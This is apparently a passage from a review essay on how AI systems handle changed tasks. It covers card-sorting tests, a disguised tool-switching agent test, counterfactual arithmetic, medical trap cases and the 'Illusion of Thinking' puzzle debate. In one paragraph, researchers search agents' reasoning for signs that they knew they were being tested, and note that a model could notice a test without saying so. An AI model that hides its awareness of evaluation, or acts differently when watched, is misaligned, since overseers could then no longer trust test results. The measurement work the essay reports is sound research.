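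Newer models do better with rare events. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) used 178 tropical cyclones to test three AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. For 2025, they compared two of the models with the physics-based system of the European weather centre, ECMWF. One of the two, FGN, predicted the storm's position better in about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. However, both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based system stayed within 10% of the reference data on average. Some of this error may come from the AI models' early training data, which also understate cyclone winds.

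Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that probabilistic AI models also beat the European system on record-breaking heat in every region they studied. They attribute many earlier failures to unsuitable scoring. A model that must give a single forecast may predict the average of the possible outcomes, which makes extremes look milder than they would in its full range of forecasts.

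This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the result with the missing storms. That experiment compared versions of the same model that differed in their training data, so both had the same disadvantage. The newer studies show that AI can forecast rare events well, but not that it can forecast events beyond anything in its training data. They didn't remove strong storms from training, and a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be normal in another.

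There is some evidence that a model can generate storms more extreme than any in its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. When its developers kept the most extreme storms out of the training data, it still produced many storms in that range. But generating a plausible storm is easier than forecasting what a particular storm will do next week.

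### Remedies and how far they work

The most obvious remedy is to train the system on the changed task as well. In the earlier *HackAtari* study, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents directly on nine changed games. In seven, the agents roughly matched or beat the original agents' scores on the original game. In Pong with the motionless opponent, for instance, the average score rose from −12.6 without this training to 18.1 with it. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, with the dangers removed, the agents still scored 0, although people found these versions much easier. Retraining fixes one known weakness at a time, so it doesn't prepare the agent for changes nobody thought of. It can also make a network forget what it learned before.

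Varied training is meant to help with that. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, though some of it remained even with 16,000. But variety only helps with the features that vary. Agents in CoinRun were supposed to reach a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which agents had learned to run to the end instead. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agents still handled new layouts very well but could run past the coin.

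Developers can also build in some of what people take for granted. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen, such as their positions and sizes, instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected most of these agents. One that received objects as plain shapes scored about 96 in Boxing whether its boxer was red or not. The most robust agent, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost only 20% of its performance overall. But when the rules or movements in a game changed, these agents often failed too, and some of the more robust ones were less skilled at the original games. Two of them scored 38 and 21 in the original version of Breakout, where PPO working from pixels scored 391.

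A more ambitious approach is to train agents to adapt. In 2023 a DeepMind team presented AdA, an agent trained on a huge variety of small tasks in a simulated 3D world. It got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. Training rewarded it for doing well across those attempts, so it learned to use the early ones to find out how the task worked. After training, with its weights fixed, it could work out many unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as people.

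AdA's quick adaptation to new puzzles is much closer to human flexibility than anything the Atari agents did. But developing this ability took a vast amount of practice, and the new puzzles came from the same simulated world, with the same kinds of objects and rules. The experiment didn't test whether AdA could adapt to a different game, such as Pong.

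## Giving people's flexibility tests to AI models

An agent trained on Atari games can't take a card-sorting test, because it can only press the buttons of its own game. General-purpose models can, and researchers have now given them several of the flexibility tests that psychologists use. Early results were poor. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives the example of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. After it had learned to match cards by colour, the rule changed to shape, and it was then right only 25.1% of the time. Blind guessing would score about the same in the standard test, which has four key cards.

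Later models do far better, but their scores depend heavily on how the tester sets up the test.

### Decisions before the first card

The tester first has to choose whether to show the model pictures of the cards or describe them in words, such as "two red triangles". With a description, the model doesn't have to recognise colours or count shapes, so a failure is more likely to come from trouble with the rule.

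If a card matches one key card in both colour and shape, a correct choice doesn't show whether the model is sorting by colour or by shape. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a version of the test that avoids this problem by using only cards that share at most one property with any key card.

Testers usually send the model the whole record of its earlier moves with each new card, so it can look up what a person would have to remember. This makes the test easier, but it also makes failures easier to interpret. Forgetting can look like rigidity in people, but it is a much less likely explanation when the model has the full record.

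Testers also decide how long each rule lasts and how much to reveal about the changes. People became more rigid the more they practised Luchins's water-jar problems, so a rule that lasts for only a few cards may be too easy a test.

Finally, the model's scores need to be compared with people's. Burnell and colleagues recommend a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the model. Most studies don't meet this standard. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, for example, uses existing data from 375 undergraduates, a large but unrepresentative sample.

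### Human-level card sorting, if the model reasons first

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of 2024 that accept images. The rule changed after ten correct cards in a row. Each model took the test ten times in each of four conditions, and 30 healthy people aged 20 to 35 took it for comparison. The people completed 4.7 categories on average. The models' averages were:

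| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, immediate answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Descriptions, immediate answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pictures, reasoning first | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Descriptions, reasoning first | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

All three models did about as well as people when the models read descriptions and wrote out their reasoning. When they were given pictures instead, only Claude did about as well as people. None of the models could do the task at all without writing out their reasoning. This fits the idea that writing out the steps lets a model abandon its first guess.

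All three models read the cards fairly well, naming every colour and shape correctly, although GPT-4o nearly always counted six cards in a picture of five. Hao and colleagues suggest that even occasional misreadings greatly reduce performance on this test. If a model misreads a card and is then told its answer is wrong, it may treat the rule as having changed and abandon a correct one.

When Claude had to answer immediately from pictures, it made 3.1 perseverative errors on average, compared with 6.9 for people. But it hardly ever settled on a rule, so it had few chances to make this kind of error. The lower count therefore doesn't show that Claude was more flexible.

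Small changes to the instructions also affected scores. The original prompt said that the rule would never combine several characteristics. When the researchers removed that sentence, Gemini's score fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's fell by only 0.3. Presumably the two weaker models started considering more complicated rules. If so, the drop reflects difficulty choosing among hypotheses more than difficulty abandoning an old one.

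Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found strong results in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They compared five models with 120 people on a reworded card-sorting test, and most of the models outperformed the people.

### NeuroCognition: ten models and eleven people

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) introduces NeuroCognition, a set of three human tests adapted for models: card sorting, matrix puzzles like Raven's, and a test of spatial working memory. In the memory test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player never reopens a box that must be empty.

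The rule in their card-sorting test changes after five correct cards in a row. The easy version has six rules to complete (colour, shape and number, twice each) and at most 64 guesses. The hard version adds the background colour as a fourth possible rule. For each rule, the score is

5 ÷ number of guesses needed to complete the rule

and 0 if the player never completes it. The final score is the average over all the rules.

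Suppose a model needs 6 guesses for each of the first two rules, 8 for the third and 10 for the fourth, then runs out of guesses on the fifth. Its score is (5/6 + 5/6 + 5/8 + 5/10 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6, or about 0.47.

Even an excellent player is unlikely to score 1. The first guess after a rule change will usually be wrong, because the player doesn't yet know that the rule has changed. That brings the total to six guesses and the score to 5/6, or 0.83, so a score around 0.8 is close to the practical maximum.

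Eleven people aged 18 to 29 took the test, both with and without a record of their earlier moves. Here are their averages beside those of five of the ten models, which always had the record:

| Test-taker | Text, easy | Text, hard | Pictures, easy | Pictures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without the record | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People with the record | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
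| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as people throughout. Grok 4.1 Fast did just as well with text but very poorly with pictures. The rules and feedback were the same in both formats, so its low score on pictures can't measure how flexibly it handles a change of rule.

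Qwen3-VL is a better candidate for real rigidity because it also failed when the test was given as text. In the easy text version, on 73% of the turns where it could have chosen a rule that the feedback had already excluded, it did so.

Haznitrama and colleagues report that among the weaker models, most errors with pictures came after the model had found the right rule. Some models returned to a rule they had seen fail, while others drifted away from the right one. On the hard pictures, o4-mini was wrong on 44% of its turns after it had got three in a row right under the current rule. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models never drifted in this way. Poor visual perception may explain part of the drifting, for the reason Hao and colleagues give. Kopp's neurological patients, by contrast, clung to rejected rules far more often than they dropped correct ones.

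The instructions told the models that "incorrect" meant either a mistake or a changed rule, and people also heard that the rule would change from time to time. The test therefore measures how well someone finds the new rule, but provides little evidence about whether they would have suspected a change on their own.

The gap between text and pictures also appeared in the other two tests. In the hard version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 with a text description added, although the description contained nothing that the pictures didn't show. People, by contrast, improved when they could see their earlier moves, from an average of 0.90 to 0.98, and all of them blamed their errors on forgetting.

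With the matrices, the format even reversed the ranking of people and models, so a tester who used only one format would reach the wrong conclusion about who is better at abstract reasoning. People solve about 81% of the picture puzzles, according to an earlier study, while the best model, Qwen3-VL, solved about 49%. When the researchers built matrices from strings of letters, digits and symbols, nine people got only 43% right in the multiple-choice version and GPT-5 got 54%.

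### When a tool silently stops working

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) disguised a version of the card-sorting test as office work. An agent receives a series of requests to arrange meetings. To find a free slot, it can use three groups of five tools, which all do the same job under different names. Only one group works at any time, and the others return only a failure message. The agent has to find out which group works and isn't told when this changes.

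A run lasts 90 turns. The working group changes after turn 15 and may change again after turns 40 and 65. After turn 40, Ye copies the run, with its full history, into three continuations. In one, the first group starts working again. In another, a group that has never worked takes over, and in the third nothing changes. Ye splits each continuation into three again after turn 65, which gives nine endings from each starting run. Since the continuations share the same past, differences between them come from the change or from chance. Psychologists can't make this comparison with people because they can't copy a person halfway through a test.

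The main measure is set-shifting accuracy. For each period after a change, Ye calculates the share of the agent's slot-finding calls that went to the working group, then multiplies the shares together. If an agent makes 80% of its calls to the working group after the first change and 50% after the second, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A third period at 50% would reduce it to 0.2, although the agent did no worse than before, so comparisons are fair only between runs with the same number of periods.

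Ye tested four models in 16 runs each, then did a smaller number of runs with an extra prompt. The prompt told the agent to keep using whatever had just worked, switch groups as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn.

| Model | Accuracy by default | Accuracy with the extra prompt | Tasks completed by default after a change to a never-used group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 87% |
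| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 60% |

By default, GPT-5.5 had nearly the lowest accuracy but the highest rate of completed tasks. This is possible because a task counts as complete if the agent uses at least one working slot-finder, calls the necessary supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, even if it also calls broken tools. An agent that calls one working and one broken tool on every turn could finish every task, but its accuracy over three periods would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13.

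GPT-5.5 did roughly this, usually keeping the working group in use and calling other groups alongside it. In eight of the nine endings, it completed 87 to 100% of the tasks in the final period. It completed only 69% in the ninth, in which the first group came back and a new one then replaced it. So GPT-5.5 sometimes missed the change, but much less often than one would infer from its accuracy.

DeepSeek's failures look much more like perseveration. In one run, it settled on the first group at the start and never switched. At turn 41, two of its tools failed, and it wrote only "All failed" in its reasoning. It then took times from a tool meant for comparing time zones, drafted the email and finished. It did the same on every later turn until the next branching point, with only the names and dates changing.

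Ye replaced the bare failure messages with ones that described the tool as temporarily unavailable, to test whether the agents had too little information. Neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek adapted any better, although the samples were small.

The extra prompt helped both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, but for partly different reasons. It banned mixing groups, which had lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy. Much of that model's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 therefore reflects a change in how many tools it called, and it would be wrong to say that a rigid model became flexible. Without the prompt, DeepSeek missed the working group altogether on 36% of turns after a change to a new group, and with the prompt this fell to zero. The two weaker models hardly improved.

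Ye also ran Claude Opus 4.8 six times on one sequence of changes. When a new group of tools took over, Claude completed 99% of the tasks but made only about a third of its calls to that group. When the first group started working again, Claude made 97% of its calls to it. Claude seems to have been more cautious with unfamiliar tools than with familiar ones. These figures are from mid-2026, and stronger models have come out since.

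### What a score may be measuring

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after in the kind of test-taker it is given to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several checks, including whether the tasks cover the important aspects of the ability, whether scores predict performance elsewhere, and whether they correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on tests of other things.

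GPT-5.5's accuracy of 0.14 mostly reflects hedging, so it is not a valid measure of rigidity. Whether hedging is a fault depends on the job. Extra calls take time and cost money, but having another result available is sensible if a tool can fail at any moment. GPT-5.5's hedging also depended on how the tools were presented. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, it called all five when they were described as parts of one service, but about one when they were described as rival providers. Ye recommends reporting completed tasks, use of the working group and the number of groups called as separate results, which would have prevented the confusion between hedging and rigidity.

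High scores can mislead too. Card sorting has been in the psychological literature since 1948, so a model's training data probably includes the fact that the rule will change without warning, and how to find the new one. Chollet points to an older version of this problem, in which developers work out the solution to a human intelligence test and write it into a program. A program of only a few lines would do very well at card sorting but couldn't do anything else. It would keep a list of the possible rules, cross one off after each "wrong", and start again when a rule that was working fails.

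*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends rewording well-known test items and comparing several equivalent versions. If a model does better on the familiar wording, it is probably relying on recall. Hao and colleagues had tried this by disguising the card test as one about alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and numbers of moons replacing shapes, colours and numbers. The models did about as well on this version as on the cards, so they were probably not relying on memorised cards or phrases, but they could still have recognised the kind of puzzle despite the new wording.

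Hiding the test in ordinary work is a stronger precaution. Ye searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew they were being tested. DeepSeek's 35,095 reasoning entries contained no explicit references to a test, benchmark or experiment, and MiMo's 44,240 contained 37. These low counts suggest the test wasn't obvious, though a model could notice it without writing that down.

There is little evidence so far that card-sorting scores predict flexibility elsewhere. Haznitrama and colleagues compared the ten models' scores on the hard text version with a test of how well models cope when the task changes in the middle of a conversation. The correlation was 0.24. With only ten models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the result says almost nothing either way. (The overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard AI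 benchmarks, which suggests that it partly reflects how capable a model is in general.)

### Should machines take human tests at all?

Li and colleagues argue that psychological tests are useful because they are artificial. A medical case mixes knowledge, risk and uncertainty, so when a model gets it wrong, it is hard to tell why. Card sorting requires almost no knowledge and has only a few recognisable errors. Burnell and colleagues add that people are the obvious reference point for general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent decades working out which abilities matter and how to separate them.

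Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, think it is a mistake to give AI models tests designed for people. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular group of people, and its scores have their usual meaning only for that group.

Their objection can be stated precisely in terms of measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same level of ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A card-sorting test that uses pictures would not meet this condition if Grok 4.1 Fast were as flexible as a person but scored much lower because it kept misreading the cards. Researchers usually check for invariance by comparing how each test item relates to the underlying ability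 in the two groups, but with AI models it isn't clear what the group is. Thousands of models are available, but many are variants of a few originals, and researchers don't agree on whether one model should count as an individual or as a whole population.

Models can also score well by behaving differently from people. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, players bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and raised their bets as the odds improved. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds and scored higher than the people. Their strategy was close to the best one for maximising winnings.

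Sühr and colleagues are right that a human-level score doesn't show that a model has the human ability, and Haznitrama and colleagues concede the same about their own benchmark. But this objection applies less to the behaviour that the tests record. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool for 25 turns is unhelpful, whether or not "cognitive flexibility" is the right name for what it lacks. Procedures from human tests are good for exposing such behaviour, as long as testers report what the model did and check other explanations before concluding that it has or lacks an ability.

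Sühr and colleagues prefer tests designed for AI from the start. Such tests could use experiments that are impossible with people, such as changing a model's training or altering one detail of a question and asking it again. Ye's branching runs partly take this approach while keeping the basic idea of card sorting. Burnell and colleagues say that neither kind of test replaces trying a particular agent on the actual work when deciding whether to deploy it.

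## Changing familiar problems to catch fixed habits

Testers check whether a language model works out its answers to well-known problems or repeats them from its training. They change the detail that decides the answer and leave the rest alone. A model that answers from habit will tend to give the old answer. Luchins tested people the same way with his last water-jar problem, and Blüml and colleagues tested game-playing agents with altered Atari games.

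Addition in base 9 is a simple example. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 27 and 62, we first add 7 and 2 to get nine, which is 10 in base 9, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, which is 100 in base 9.

Someone adding out of habit would answer 89, which isn't a possible number in base 9. A model that gives this answer has probably done ordinary addition, while an answer of 110 probably comes from a slip in carrying.

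Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this method on 11 tasks with GPT-4 and three other models of the time. The tasks included arithmetic in other bases, a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords on retuned guitars. The models consistently did worse on the changed tasks, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

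A model could fail because it overlooked the instruction to use base 9, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. The check gave the same instruction with an easier question, such as which number follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misreading the instruction doesn't explain most of its errors.

How familiar a base was mattered more than how close it was to base 10. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in the rarer bases 9 and 11. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between ordinary and changed problems but did not close it. However, models that were better at the ordinary tasks were generally better at the changed ones too, which suggests that some of their skill carried over. Some changed tasks may also have been slightly harder, since base 11 has an extra digit. Wu and colleagues did not test people,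 but expected them to cope given enough time.

### Medical cases with one altered detail

A doctor who sticks to a familiar diagnosis can harm a patient. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems for this habit with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a nearly identical trap case, in which the researchers replaced the key evidence so that a competing disease became the correct diagnosis.

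In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker with a family history of collapsed lung has sudden, knife-like chest pain, trouble breathing, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lung. A model fails the trap case if it still diagnoses a collapsed lung.

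The main measure is the bias trap rate. It uses only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the control case correctly:

bias trap rate = number of these pairs in which the model repeats the old diagnosis in the trap case ÷ number of these pairs

Suppose a model sees 200 pairs and gets 100 control cases right. In the trap versions of those 100, it repeats the old diagnosis 50 times, gives the new correct one 30 times and names some other disease 20 times. Its bias trap rate is 50 ÷ 100 = 50%. The other 100 pairs don't count, because the model has no correct control diagnosis to repeat.

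Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested 17 systems: 15 models and two teams of agents built on one of those models. Here are six of them:

| Model | Control case right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |
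| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% |

The two medical models had the highest and lowest bias trap rates of all 17 systems. Lingshu's low rate is not a sign of skill, since it got only 15% of the control cases right. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more prone to the trap because they have learned the usual patterns too well. But GPT-5 also got both cases right more often than any other system.

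A rate of about 50% is less damning than it sounds, because a model choosing at random between the two diseases would also score 50%. In the published figures for the trap cases that counted, GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time and gave the new one 29% of the time. So when it named one of the two diseases, it chose the old one 64% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 75%. Both models leaned towards the old diagnosis but also often changed their answer.

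The researchers also examined the written reasoning of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and found three ways in which they went wrong:

- Blindness: the model never mentions the altered evidence.
- Underthinking: it mentions the evidence but doesn't work out what follows from it.
- Overthinking: it invents an explanation that makes the evidence fit the old diagnosis.

Blindness accounted for roughly 35% of GPT-5's errors, underthinking for 43% and overthinking for 22%.

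GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on cases that they had helped to select. The three models judged whether each trap case really pointed to the new diagnosis, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of them agreed that it did. This probably made the test easier for these models, if it had any effect. GPT-5 also sorted the errors, including its own, into the three types, and human experts checked only some of its decisions. The percentages for the three types are therefore less trustworthy than the bias trap rates.

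Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them. However, the researchers compared the systems only with each other, not with doctors. They also picked patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely. A careful doctor might well hesitate over the young man with chest pain until a scan came back, so nobody knows how low a bias trap rate should be.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues reduced the rate of this habit from 43% to 38% by making Qwen3-32B look up and weigh the evidence for and against each candidate disease. Letting the system learn from practice cases as well lowered the rate to 34%.

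### Trick questions that doctors also answered

An earlier study did include doctors. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which often suggests bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Asked about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended using the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

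Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. The difference is statistically significant, but five people are a small sample, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

These questions also have no ordinary versions for comparison. A model that misses the question about the patient with no brain may have followed a habit, or it may have treated the strange description as a mistake. MedEinst handles this problem better because its cases are paired.

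Kim and colleagues checked for faulty questions by examining the 20 that most of the physicians got wrong. Over 15 runs, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of these and consistently wrong on 40%. The researchers argue that its answers would have varied if the questions were faulty. This is a reasonable test for ambiguous questions, but it can't detect an error in the answer key, because a good model would then be marked wrong every time. They also read through the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians missed and found no systematic flaws, which is more reassuring.

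### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved problems like this about as well as people or better. (Holyoak had also run the tumour experiment with Mary Gick.)

The ordinary alphabet appears throughout a model's training data, so critics changed the problems. Hodel and West, in *Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), used longer steps, such as moving a letter two places along instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols. Suppose a shuffled alphabet begins m q a z f t. If m q a z changes to m q a f, then q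 a z f should change to q a z t. A solver who still uses the ordinary alphabet will answer q a z g. People did well with the new alphabets, but the GPT models did much worse than before.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the changed problems also test counting. To find the right letter, a model has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at then. When the researchers let GPT-4 count by writing and running code, it did about as well as people and explained its answers accurately.

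This is good evidence that GPT-4 had understood the analogy, since nobody could have put these alphabets in its training data. But the counting explanation works better for long steps than for single ones, which only require finding the neighbouring letter. Lewis and Mitchell also included comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues.

The remaining dispute is partly about whether to judge GPT-4 alone or with a code tool. It could adapt to a new alphabet with the tool, but often could not without it. A user who always has the tool can rely on the better result. Researchers who want to know what the model itself has learned need the result without the tool, because people did the task without such help.

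### Longer puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the size of four familiar puzzles but kept their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 255 for eight. The same procedure works for any number of disks, so someone who knows it should mainly need patience to solve larger versions.

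The reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved puzzles with few disks but began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy soon fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. The Apple team concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

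Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Among other complaints, he argued that long solutions run into limits on output. At about 10 tokens (pieces of text) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks but not for 13. This can't explain failures at eight disks, as Lawsen accepted, but he argued that models often stop early to keep an answer short. One model had written that the pattern continues and that it would stop there.

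In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that the models made mistakes long before they reached their output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Cutting an answer short for brevity would leave it incomplete but would not make its moves illegal.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of a single answer explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from where it had stopped. It still began to fail at about eight disks, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

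Lawsen was clearly right that some cases of another puzzle can't be solved. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team had counted the models' answers as failures. The revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The team pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves, and suggested that larger river crossings might be rare in the training data.

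When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, it did well with three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably took even 100 pairs across. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, a combination that allows few solutions. The number of moves a puzzle required was therefore a poor guide to how well the model did.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple team objected that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. Writing the program shows that a model can produce the right procedure, but not that it can carry out all 32,767 moves itself without a mistake. Many people couldn't do that either, and *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM piece that sides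 with Apple, concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

A sudden fall in accuracy may look as if the model has stopped reasoning, but it can have a simpler cause. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a model makes small errors in picking out the relevant parts of its text, and that its answer goes wrong once these errors add up to more than a certain threshold. Their formula has two parameters, the noise rate r and the number of ways an answer can go wrong. If that number is 2, the formula becomes

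accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and only 22% at 200. If each step instead had the same independent chance of error, a model with 98% accuracy at 50 would still have 92% at 200.

The formula fitted most of the results from 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but it failed completely on one task. A steep drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has abandoned its method. It is still a real failure for anyone who needs all 255 moves to be right, but it is a failure to stay accurate over many steps rather than an inability to give up a habit.

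### Finding out why a model failed

These disputes suggest several checks to make before blaming a wrong answer on a lack of ability:

| Other possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The model misread the question | Ask something much easier that depends on the same instruction |
| It lacks a fact it needs | Ask about the fact separately |
| It ran out of room | Find the first wrong step, and ask for the answer in short stages |
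| The question is faulty | Have a program or several experts solve it first, and check the answer key |
| The change made the task harder | Give both versions to people |
| The error was chance | Repeat both versions several times |

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, gave six models questions about clinical trials and patients, and separately checked whether they knew the facts needed to answer them. In one example, a patient with severe kidney disease is taking a large dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The main question is whether she can expect to benefit, and the check is whether the dose is dangerous for someone with her condition. Overall, the models got 92% of the checks right but only 25% of the main questions. They seemed to know the relevant facts without applying them.

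The answer key may account for part of this gap. In one type of question, patients improve after taking a drug, but the trial has no comparison group. The model has to decide whether this supports the statement that the treatment was effective, contradicts it or leaves it open. The answer key gives "contradicts", which Jullien and colleagues define as meaning that the two can't both be true. But a drug may well work even if nobody has tested it properly, so "leaves it open" is the better answer, and a model that chose it would have been marked wrong.

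### Results on newer models

The long-puzzle test was rerun most recently, in April 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both released in late 2025. Accuracy still fell sharply once the puzzles became large enough, often by more than 50%, and doing better on one kind did not mean doing better on others.

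Utsho and colleagues expect real reasoning to get worse gradually, so they take the sharp falls as a sign that the models rely on fragile shortcuts. Raju and Netrapalli's formula shows why a sharp fall doesn't imply shortcuts. Utsho and colleagues also define the point of collapse as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has such a point, so finding one is not evidence of a collapse. The lack of carry-over between puzzles is better evidence of inflexibility.

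The other scores come from older models. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2023, the letter-string studies tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the newest models in MedEinst are from 2025. None of these scores is a reliable estimate for the strongest models of December 2026. Testers can easily write new versions of the tasks, and these would be better than the published ones, which may now be in current models' training data.

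## Puzzles the system has not seen: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

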